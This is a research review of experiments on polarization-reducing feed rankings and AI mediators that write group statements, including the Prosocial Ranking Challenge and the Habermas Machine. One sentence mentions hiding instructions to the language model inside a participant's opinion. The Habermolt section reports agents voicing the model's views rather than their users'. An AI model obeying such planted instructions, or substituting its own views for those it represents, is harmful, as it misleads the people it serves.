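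Meta says that more than 1.4 million contributors have produced over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the United States saw one in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that these numbers are weak evidence of effectiveness. They amount to about one note for every 28 contributors, and they don't include how many misleading posts went without a note or how long the notes took to appear. Meta says it is still working out how best to share information about the system. It should at least publish those two missing figures for political posts before it replaces fact-checkers in another country.

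## Experiments that compare several objectives side by side

The published effects of two objectives, such as a hostility penalty and cross-group approval, are hard to compare fairly because researchers tested them on different platforms, in different months, with different people and survey questions. Testing several rankings in one experiment with a shared control group allows a fairer comparison, but only a few research teams have done this.

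### Five rankings in one trial

The largest comparison is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users in the United States. They surveyed these users at sign-up, again just before the November election, and again just before the January inauguration. The final sample was 9,386 people. Two-sevenths of those who enrolled kept the platforms' own rankings as a control group, and one-seventh received each of five new rankings. The researchers chose the first two rankings below themselves, and the other three won places through a competition judged by experts.

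- Uprank Bridging is the ranking described earlier that rewards good qualities, using Perspective scores for posts and comments.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the version that also subtracts bad qualities.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political 20% of posts with posts that contradict partisan stereotypes.
- Diverse Approval replaces posts about political and social issues with similar posts that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value.
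- Add News inserts posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings.

The first two only reorder posts the platform has already selected, but they moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

For Challenging Stereotypes, GPT-4o searched for ideologically surprising posts, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California, or a prominent conservative praising a Democrat. The ranking also included posts that a participant would probably disagree with from a source they usually agreed with, and posts they would probably agree with from a source they usually disagreed with. It filtered out outrage bait and conspiracy theories, and alternated between liberal and conservative posts.

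Under Diverse Approval, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging each post would be to an average Republican and an average Democrat. Among posts that scored at least 3 for both, the software favored those with a higher score for the less enthusiastic party, much as Remesh does with approval rates. If political and social posts made up less than 15% of a feed, the software added more of them.

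Add News drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. It limited these posts to 15% of what a person saw in a day. It then picked the posts most similar to what that person had been seeing. This step did not preserve the political balance, so some people may have received a more one-sided selection than the original mix.

The rankings differ in more than their objectives. Three of them bring in posts from outside the feed, and only the two Perspective rankings also reorder comments. The Perspective rankings started on September 6, about a month before the others. A difference between two groups could come from any of these features.

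### The average effects

This table gives the effects on survey answers, pooled across all five rankings, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Change, in SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Quality of user experience | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Social trust | +0.062 | +0.005 to +0.119 |
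| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to +0.055 |
| Belief that opponents support violence | +0.018 | −0.035 to +0.071 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to +0.067 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to +0.034 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to +0.066 |

The first row includes the 1.5-degree narrowing of the warmth gap, which is not quite significant by itself (the interval runs from a narrowing of 3.0 degrees to a widening of 0.1). Social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Participants were asked whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful", so the increase may reflect something broader than feelings about parties. However, the researchers had registered social trust only as a secondary outcome.

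The user experience index is based on whether people said they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something bad for the world, or had an experience that affected them negatively. The evidence that the new feeds made user experience slightly worse (p is about 0.002) is stronger than the evidence for the other main result, that they made people dislike their opponents less (p is about 0.02). With ten primary outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. Of these two results, only the first meets that threshold. The correction may be too strict for polarization, since four of the five rankings were designed to reduce it.

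The nonsignificant results further down the table differ in precision. The trial would probably have detected a change of 0.05 SD in support for violence. The knowledge test, in which people judged whether five headlines were true, was much less precise. Removing reshares from Facebook in 2020 lowered news knowledge by about 0.07 SD, and this trial could easily have missed an effect of that size. Knowledge fell by 0.147 SD among participants who were not Democrats, but Democrats showed no such fall. The difference needs a follow-up, but it may not be a real side effect, because each survey used new headlines and the published model does not seem to allow for the possibility that Democrats found the later ones easier.

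### Whether people spent less time on the platforms

Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7% of the average of roughly 5.5 minutes) and by 0.20 on Reddit (about 11% of 1.8), but rose by 0.32 on X (about 11% of 3.0). The increase on X is the main support for the paper's claim that platforms can reduce polarization without losing engagement.

These averages are supposed to cover all five rankings, but they match the paper's separate estimates for the two Perspective rankings to within 0.001 minutes. The figures for likes, comments and other reactions have the same problem.

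The statistical model is a likely cause, because it compares people on the same date who are also the same number of days from the start of their treatment. For most of the control group, the researchers counted days from early September, when the Perspective rankings began. Someone whose ranking began in October would be on day 10 when most of the control group was on about day 40, so the model had almost nobody to compare them with.

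If this is right, the increase of 0.32 minutes on X covers only two of the five rankings. Averaging the five separate estimates, weighting by group size, gives an increase of about 0.13 minutes on X and decreases of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.11 on Reddit. The direction of each effect stays the same, but the increase on X shrinks by more than half. The survey results come from a different model and don't have this problem.

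The increase on X also conflicts with the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which people spent somewhat less time on X when the software demoted hostile posts. The Perspective rankings differed in that they also promoted thoughtful posts and ran for months instead of a week. But nobody has explained why the new rankings would increase time on X and reduce it on Facebook. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it does not know either.

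### The results for each ranking

The first three numeric columns are in standard deviations, and the last three are in minutes per day. A dagger marks results that Stray and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Social trust | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
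| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.097† | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.041 | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.078 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.068 | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only two rankings significantly reduced polarization, but this does not show that they work better than the other three. If all five had the same true effect, chance alone would still give their estimates a standard deviation of about 0.014, given the standard errors reported earlier. The actual standard deviation is about 0.016. By a rough calculation, even the largest difference, 0.033 SD between Add News and Diverse Approval, is not significant. The team also says that the trial lacked the statistical power to tell the rankings apart.

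The same caution applies to the two Perspective rankings. Stray and colleagues suggest that demoting outrage may matter as well as promoting good qualities, because only the version that did both had a significant effect. This is plausible and fits the result of demoting hostile posts on X. But the difference between the two versions was not significant, so this trial adds little support for the idea.

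The trial is not a good test of cross-group approval, even though Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to it, had a weak result. The ranking's scores came from a language model instead of votes, and the researchers did not systematically validate them. The posts came mainly from news media, civil society organizations and politicians, so the posts participants saw differed in source as well as in approval.

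The team also changed the ranking while it was running. It raised the minimum share of political and social posts to 20% and then lowered it, admitted a wider range of news sources, and later excluded local politics. Until October 21, a bug stopped the ranking from working for people who reached X through its old twitter.com address. The confidence interval for the ranking's effect on polarization runs from a reduction of 0.046 SD to an increase of 0.024 SD, so the ranking may have reduced polarization as much as Add News did, or not at all.

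Challenging Stereotypes had a clearer theory behind it, that people dislike their opponents partly because they overestimate how extreme those opponents are. If the ranking had corrected such beliefs, participants' estimates of the other party's support for violence should have fallen. They instead rose by 0.072 SD, just short of significance. Perhaps posts about surprising exceptions remind people of the stereotype. A simpler possibility is that the posts rarely mentioned violence and the increase was due to chance.

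### Adding news

The result for Add News is easier to believe because it resembles an earlier one. In a Facebook experiment published by the economist Ro'ee Levy in 2021, people subscribed to news outlets from the other political side. Stray and colleagues report that polarization fell by 0.03 SD, or 0.96 degrees on the thermometer, compared with 0.044 SD for Add News. The two interventions were fairly different, because Levy's participants had to subscribe to opposing outlets themselves, whereas Add News automatically inserted posts from across the political spectrum.

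Why Add News works is unclear. It was the only ranking designed mainly to inform people, but its estimated effect on news knowledge was −0.089 SD, which is not significant and in the wrong direction. Calm reporting may have left less room for angry posts, or people may have learned things that the five-headline test didn't cover. News can also increase polarization when it supports what readers already think, so a platform that copied Add News without checking the mix of outlets might get the opposite result.

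Add News also had the largest decline in user experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may displace posts people value. They add that their rankings did not go through the cycle of user testing that a platform would normally carry out before a launch. Some of the decline might therefore be avoidable.

Based on the estimates alone, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" performed best overall. It significantly reduced polarization and increased social trust, with no significant decline in user experience. A designer could reasonably try it first, though with a replacement for the Perspective classifiers.

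### How far to trust the trial

The final survey is weaker evidence of a lasting effect than it appears, because the published estimate combines it with the pre-election survey, which more people answered (5,700 compared with 3,739). At the time of the pre-election survey, the three later rankings had been running on Facebook for only one to two weeks. An estimate from the final survey alone would better test whether the effect lasts, but it would be less precise.

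Much of the effect may come from X. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the trial, the reduction in polarization was 0.015 SD instead of 0.027 and was no longer significant. This analysis used only about half the data, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a designer at Facebook or Reddit should expect a reduction smaller than 0.027 SD.

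Of the participants, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 43% had a college degree. Affective polarization fell by similar amounts among Democrats and others, which makes the partisan imbalance less of a concern. The group sizes in the paper's table add up to 9,709 instead of 9,386, but this seems harmless. The table apparently includes about 320 people who kept the extension for a week but never completed the first survey.

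Jigsaw helped pay for the two rankings that used its classifiers, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. Random assignment and a public plan limit how much a sponsor could influence the results, and one of the two rankings had no statistically significant effect. Still, the paper declares no competing interests, which is hard to reconcile with a company helping to fund a test of its own product.

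The team has not yet analyzed the text of the 196 million posts and comments it recorded. It expects to write at least two more papers, which could show how much each ranking changed what people read. Some members are also building GreenEarth, open-source software for custom feeds on Bluesky and related apps, which would let researchers test rankings without a browser extension.

### Consensus and accuracy

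A smaller experiment tested cross-group approval with real votes. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) compared five ways of choosing posts for 1,000 Americans, half liberal and half conservative. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes the experiment's two stages.

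1. A first group of 500 people voted 72 short argumentative posts up or down, or ignored them. The posts covered six topics, including social media regulation, religion and forecasts about society.
2. The other 1,000 people stated their own beliefs on the same topics, read feeds of three posts each, and stated their beliefs again. The votes from the first stage determined which posts they saw.

One condition chose posts at random. A second chose those with the most reactions of any kind, and a third, called personalized engagement, chose posts that the reader's own political side had approved. The bridging condition chose posts that both sides had approved. The last condition, intelligence-based ranking, chose posts expected to make the group's judgments more accurate.

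Personalized engagement left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other condition. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, and intelligence-based ranking made factual judgments more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did. The paper's abstract reports "partial support" for the predictions about bridging and intelligence-based ranking. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that small changes to a ranking can have large effects.

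This is better evidence for cross-group approval than the Diverse Approval result, because the votes came from real people. It also shows why designers have to choose an objective that suits their aim. The bridging condition was meant to produce agreement, and a group can agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Intelligence-based ranking was designed for accuracy, but it works only for questions whose answers can eventually be checked, so it could help with a forecast of next year's unemployment but not with a dispute about whether abortion is wrong.

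The experiment does not conflict with the weak result for Diverse Approval, since the two measured different things. "Polarized" here means that people's beliefs moved apart, not that they disliked each other. The participants also read a few posts on a topic and then answered a question about that topic, where an effect is easiest to find, and there was no long-term follow-up.

The condition that did worst measured engagement by approval from the reader's own side, while feeds on X and Facebook also count angry replies and time spent. Its result may be a better warning about personalizing feeds by political side than about ranking by engagement in general. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a theoretical model in which rewarding engagement and personalizing rankings together increase polarization.

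Experiments on YouTube recommendations found limited effects on polarization. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* compared a slanted system, in which three of the four videos offered at a time shared the political perspective of the last one watched, with a balanced system, in which two did. Participants chose up to five videos in a session. The difference between the two systems was fairly small, while Burton and colleagues compared feeds that could differ completely, which may explain why they found larger effects.

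### Limiting extreme accounts on Bluesky

In the Bluesky experiment, William Brady and colleagues instead built the feeds from scratch. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One imitated the engagement ranking of large platforms, one was in time order, and one used a new ranking called diversified extremity. It demoted people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

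According to Northwestern University, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the time-ordered feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterward. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also became worse at judging how appropriate others considered toxic posts, though they did not err in the direction the researchers had expected.

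This finding agrees with the earlier comparison of Twitter timelines and also shows that such a feed can change what people believe about those around them. The paper suggests that rankings influence polarization by giving people a distorted idea of what is normal.

The new ranking reduced exposure to outrage and toxicity, and it made its users better than those with the engagement feed at judging what others found acceptable. But a published summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that the ranking did not significantly change animosity and that no feed had a detectable effect on how extreme people's views were.

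The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did find less animosity, with an average reduction of about 0.03 SD, but the two results are compatible. The Bluesky experiment was only large enough to detect effects of about 0.2 SD, so it could easily have missed a reduction that small. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems, similarly finds that redesigns are better at changing what people see than at producing matching reductions in polarization.

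The results also give little reason to prefer diversified extremity to time order. Both feeds contained less contentious content than the engagement feed, and most of the published advantages of diversified extremity are over engagement ranking. The new ranking changed three things at once, so the experiment can't show whether demoting constant posters or toxic posts mattered more. Bluesky's users lean left, which is another reason to test the ranking elsewhere before relying on it.

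The feeds on Bluesky did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared, which seems to conflict with earlier work. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook and Twitter, people's own posts became 25–30% less toxic. Only 13.6% of the Bluesky participants ever engaged with toxic content, so there was little behavior to change, and the researchers could rule out large effects but not small ones. The hiding experiment also changed what people saw much more than a new ranking usually does.

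### Whether people like the alternatives

The three experiments had mixed results on user experience. The new feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge made people's experiences slightly worse on average. In the Copenhagen experiment, people rated the posts chosen by personalized engagement as more insightful than the others. But after the election, Bluesky users with the new ranking enjoyed the platform more than those with the engagement feed did.

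The experiments produced different results partly because they used different questions. According to the summary of the Bluesky paper, participants found individual posts in the new feed slightly less enjoyable, even though they liked the platform as much or more. Someone can enjoy reading one attack on the other party and still find an evening of such attacks unpleasant. Ratings of single posts, which Burton and colleagues used, would then favor engagement ranking, while questions about the whole platform might favor an alternative.

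This does not explain the decline in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which also asked about people's experiences on each platform. The decline was largest for Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, which both inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. The two Perspective rankings only reordered existing posts and had no significant effect on user experience. Diverse Approval also inserted posts, but its users reported almost no change, so the kind of post inserted must matter too.

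A platform should therefore ask users about both single posts and the platform as a whole. If it asks only about posts, it may reject a ranking that would make users happier with the platform.

### Simulated users

Human trials are slow and expensive, so some researchers first test rankings on language models that simulate users. A simulation can also change every user's feed at once, which a browser extension can't.

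In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created a small platform with 500 simulated users. Each user had a persona based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, and GPT-4o-mini generated each user's posts, reposts and follows. Timelines contained five posts from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from other accounts. Even this simple platform developed separate political camps, a small elite with most of the followers, and a slight advantage for more partisan users.

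They then tested extreme versions of six changes to see the largest effect each could have. Four changed the ranking of posts from accounts the user did not follow.

| Ranking | Improvement | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time order | Followers and reposts spread much more evenly | More partisan users gained influence |
| Demote popular posts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly | No effect on political separation |
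| Promote posts from the other party | Very little | Users still engaged mainly with their own side |
| Promote posts with good Perspective scores | More ties between parties, and less advantage for partisans | Attention became slightly more concentrated |

The other two changes, hiding follower and repost counts and hiding users' biographies, made little difference to these patterns.

Promoting posts with good Perspective scores is close to what Uprank Bridging did on real platforms, and its effect was also modest. The index Larooij and Törnberg report implies that about 8% of follows crossed party lines on the unchanged platform and 13% with the new ranking. But these are averages over five runs, and one run of the unchanged platform also reached 13%. The improvement may be real, but it is not much larger than the variation between runs of the same simulation.

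The weak effect of promoting the other party's posts matches the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues. The result for time order is harder to reconcile with the Bluesky study, where a time-ordered feed contained less outrage than an engagement feed. The two studies measured different things, and users with extreme views can gain followers even if the average feed becomes calmer. The simulation also still showed posts from strangers in its time-ordered version, while many real time-ordered feeds show only posts from accounts the user follows.

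Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the main problems may lie in how social networks grow, because people repost in anger and their reposts bring new followers to the accounts they share. This hypothesis fits evidence from X that people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced. But the simulation measured who followed and reposted whom, not affective polarization, and the language models it used in place of people may react to political posts differently. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point.

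A later simulation checked one of its results against human behavior. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting people to engage with news, a question related to the Add News ranking. The study gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts from X, 20 times each. News accounted for 1.1% of users' reactions in the unchanged feed. Adding two news posts raised this to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12.0%. Making two added posts look as if celebrities had written them raised it to 15.0%, and placing two at or near the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%.

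This suggests that position matters more than quantity, and that Add News might have had a stronger effect by placing its posts higher. The simulation matched human data on the direction of the effect of adding posts, but the comparison didn't cover the much larger effect of position. Each simulated user read all 40 posts in a single prompt, whereas people scroll and get distracted, so the position effect may partly reflect how a language model treats the beginning of a long text. More engagement with news also doesn't necessarily mean less polarization.

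A simulation that finds no effect can be misleading. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), simulated users could take at most 12 actions per round. At first, their activity hardly differed between ranking algorithms because nearly all of them had reached that limit. Further tests showed that the ranking could increase engagement.

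## AI mediators that write a statement for a group

An AI mediator writes its own candidate statements, so it can offer a group wording that none of its members had proposed, whereas a feed can only rank existing posts. The best-tested example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

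### From opinions to a statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system on small groups, usually of five people, in the United Kingdom. Each group spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
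3. Another model, called the reward model, takes one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each member privately criticizes the chosen statement. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
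7. The members say whether they prefer the original or the revised winner.

The members never talk to each other. Human mediators sometimes work this way too, meeting each side in private before they propose terms.

The ranking objective is in steps 3 and 4. The drafting model supplies the options, and the predicted rankings and voting rule decide which one counts as best. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the system's developers, credits this simulated election more than any other part of the system for the high endorsement, but gives no figure for its contribution.

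Results from an earlier version suggest instead that training the drafting model mattered more than selecting among drafts. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, compared their full system with simpler ones. Returning a single draft instead of selecting from 16 lowered agreement by 0.12 on the scale of their regression. Replacing the specially trained drafting model with an ordinary one given three examples lowered it by another 0.40. The 2024 system used a different voting rule and a newer reward model, so selection may have become more important, but the published figures don't establish that it accounts for most of the endorsement.

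Part of the objective also comes from the drafting model, because its developers trained it on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. An audit of such a system should cover those ratings as well as the voting rule.

### How the voting rule changes the winner

In this invented example, three members rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C |
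|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second member | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Third member | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Average rating | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rivals beaten head to head | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Statement B has the highest average. Statement C does best for its least satisfied member, although nobody is enthusiastic about it. Statement A wins under ranked voting because two of the three members prefer it to each alternative, and the third member's strong objection counts no more than a mild one would.

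Bakker and colleagues put the first two rules into a single formula:

W = ((1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of members, uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i, and α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. When α is 0, W is the average. As α grows, low ratings count for more, and in the limit W depends only on the lowest. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so the rule multiplies the ratings instead, much as Polis multiplies approval rates. In the table, statement A never wins. Statement B wins until α is a little below 4, and statement C wins after that.

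The formula treats one member's 6 as equal to another's, which gives members a reason to exaggerate. The first member prefers statement A and could make it win on average rating by rating statement B 2 instead of 5. This would not change the result under ranked voting, where only the order counts and A already wins. The developers' 2026 account lists such exaggeration as a drawback of adding up ratings.

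The Schulze method picks the statement that beats every other head to head, if there is one. Sometimes there isn't, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, counting each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. It picks the statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. The method also prevents identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16 drafts.

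Under the Schulze method, however, a narrow majority can overrule everyone else. In the earlier example from Chooi and colleagues, where one draft in 100 insults a minority, the method would pick the insulting draft if a slight majority preferred it and voters considered the other drafts interchangeable.

Chooi and colleagues also used simulated voters to measure how far each rule's winners violated the proportional veto. A score of 0.01 means that some coalition's share of the voters, plus the share of statements that all its members prefer to the winner, is 101%, when the limit is 100%. The Schulze method averaged 0.011 on abortion and 0.004 or less on five other topics. A rule based on vetoes averaged no more than 0.0014 on any topic. The Schulze method was clearly worse but still close to the limit, although these averages could include a few groups in which a minority did badly.

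Statements that a language model wrote without a vote could be much worse. When the model read 20 opinions about abortion from a mixed population, its statements averaged 0.006. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, the average was 0.23, worse than for a statement picked at random. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced the average to 0.11. The model may have been writing for the general public instead of the group, which is a good reason to keep a vote in the process.

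The choice of rule made less difference with real people. Bakker and colleagues compared ranking drafts by the average, the product or the lowest rating, and found no reliable difference in how much the average member or the least satisfied member agreed with the result. This is probably because one model wrote all the drafts from the same opinions, so they were similar. A designer should check that the drafts really differ before spending much time on the voting rule.

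### What the experiments found

The 2024 experiments had 5,734 participants in total. To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. These mediators received training, plus a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

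The machine's advantage over amateurs was modest. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, though members still endorsed them more strongly after adjusting for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. Speed is the more practical advantage, since the machine needed seconds and the humans needed several minutes.

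Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. They might have liked the revised statement only because they had put work into it, so another experiment with 245 people included revisions that ignored the criticisms. Members preferred revisions that took the criticisms into account.

The researchers scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a higher score means less division. A group of five split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one group out of five. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

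Reading other people's opinions did not produce this effect by itself. In a comparison group, 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. Opinions also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The quality of the statement may matter more than whether software wrote it, although this result was exploratory.

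The researchers estimated the influence of minorities by converting each text into numbers and placing it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism gave them somewhat more influence than their share of the group. The measure is rough, because a text's position on the line correlated at only 0.64 with its author's own rating. Despite the minority's added influence on the text, people still tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

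The team then recruited 200 people who matched the UK population for three weekly sessions on nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again. Across all the groups, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Opinions did not tend to shift toward the side the machine's statements favored, which is some evidence that its biases did not drive the changes. But the participants heard no experts, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group that began with a false belief could have agreed on it.

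These results are not evidence about affective polarization, because the researchers measured positions on issues and ratings of statements, not warmth toward people on the other side. They took the final measurements at the end of the session, so nobody knows whether the agreement lasted. The participants also had nothing at stake, while a group negotiating a real budget would have reasons to bluff.

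### The objection to consensus as a goal

Some critics reject the objective even if the system achieves it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarizes several of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation organized around reaching consensus, and that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together on their own terms. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández warn that technical fixes can take the politics out of political problems.

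Suppose two members of a group want to let foreign residents vote and three don't. All five might endorse "Voting rules should be fair and clear", while only four endorse a statement that sets out both positions and the reasons for them. Ranking by endorsement alone would select the first statement, but a legislature would learn more from the second. The earlier evidence on ambiguity suggests that the vaguer statement won't always win.

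The developers reply that common ground can mean whatever people accept for the purposes of a discussion, including a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Members may also endorse a text because the process was fair. This is a reasonable defense of what the system can write. But the reward model predicts only how much each member will agree with a text, so it will favor an honest account of a disagreement only when it predicts that members will agree with that account.

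Another criticism is that participants have little contact with each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. The developers concede that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. If the aim is for opponents to like each other more, this is a serious weakness and a reason to consider a facilitator in a live conversation instead.

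### Measuring whose views a statement covers

One way to answer the critics is to score statements for more than endorsement. Zaghouani proposes this objective:

score = w₁ × endorsement + w₂ × coverage + w₃ × diversity − w₄ × erasure

The software first sorts members' contributions into clusters of similar views. Coverage measures how closely some clause in the statement matches each cluster. Diversity does the same for minority clusters only, with extra weight for views that are rare, distinctive or important to participants. Erasure measures how much important criticism the statement leaves out. Participants' representatives would agree on limits for the four weights before the discussion began, and members could challenge clauses that misrepresented them.

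Zaghouani has not yet tested the proposal. Software that measures similarity may count "taxes should rise" as covering "taxes should not rise", because the two share most of their words. A statement could also score well by mentioning a minority's view only to dismiss it. One part of the proposal would help with this by deleting a contribution, generating the statement again and checking whether the clause changes. That tests whether the contribution had any influence, but not whether the influence was fair.

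*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* includes a study of Swiss political parties in which an AI agent, built from parliamentary records covering 2003–2023, represented each lawmaker. Agents from the same party deliberated about twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, using a mediation procedure based on the Habermas Machine's. The resulting statements often covered a larger share of the viewpoints within a party than its official texts did, mainly for parties on the left and in the center.

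This shows that a common statement need not hide a group's factions. It is less clear that the agents did better than the parties at the same task, because parties often write official texts to persuade voters and appear united. Party discipline also shapes what lawmakers say and how they vote, so parliamentary records may not reveal all of a party's internal disagreements.

### Fairness and scale

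Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that unfairness can enter when the system drafts statements, predicts rankings or counts votes. The 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but had no mechanism to make the drafts represent the range of views. The reward model may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English or have trouble explaining their views. Members rank the finalists themselves, but they can't bring back a draft that the predicted votes eliminated. The developers suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

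Participants may also try to manipulate the result by misstating their opinions. A cruder attack, which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* also studies, is to hide instructions to the language model inside an opinion.

The developers expect AI mediators to help most in groups too large for a human mediator. Newer language models can read thousands of opinions at once, but nobody could easily check whether the statement was faithful to them. The developers warn that maximizing endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining those statements in groups of ten, and then combining the ten results. Participants could inspect the statements at every level.

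The plan is easier to check, but it creates a new risk that minorities will have too little or too much influence. With random seating, a view held by 3% of participants would be present at only about a quarter of the tables, usually with a single supporter, and could disappear in the first round. Without random seating, an organized minority could gain too much power. If every level followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 participants could decide the outcome by filling six of the ten seats at six of the ten tables in each of six of the ten groups. The developers have not yet shown that the method works, and a trial should track what happens to small minorities at each level.

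### AI representatives

People still have to find time to write their opinions, however many a system can read. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It looks for open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those that its notes seem to cover. In each discussion, it writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement from the agents' rankings.

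Some evidence suggests that software can predict people's political preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* trained six language models on choices that Brazilians made between policies from the two main candidates' programs in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted other choices more accurately than a rule that assumes people always prefer their own side's proposals. But they were more accurate for liberal and more educated participants, and some gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the order of the two options changed. If agents like these voted on people's behalf, they would represent conservatives and less educated people less accurately.

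On Habermolt, agents that wrote from their notes produced rather similar opinions. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity within a discussion was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. More extensive notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The size of the difference is uncertain because the interview figure comes from only 33 opinions. Still, the pattern suggests that the agents were partly expressing the language model's views rather than their users' views.

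Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site had revised an opinion. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, and some probably never looked. Correcting an agent's notes affects future discussions but not opinions the agent has already submitted.

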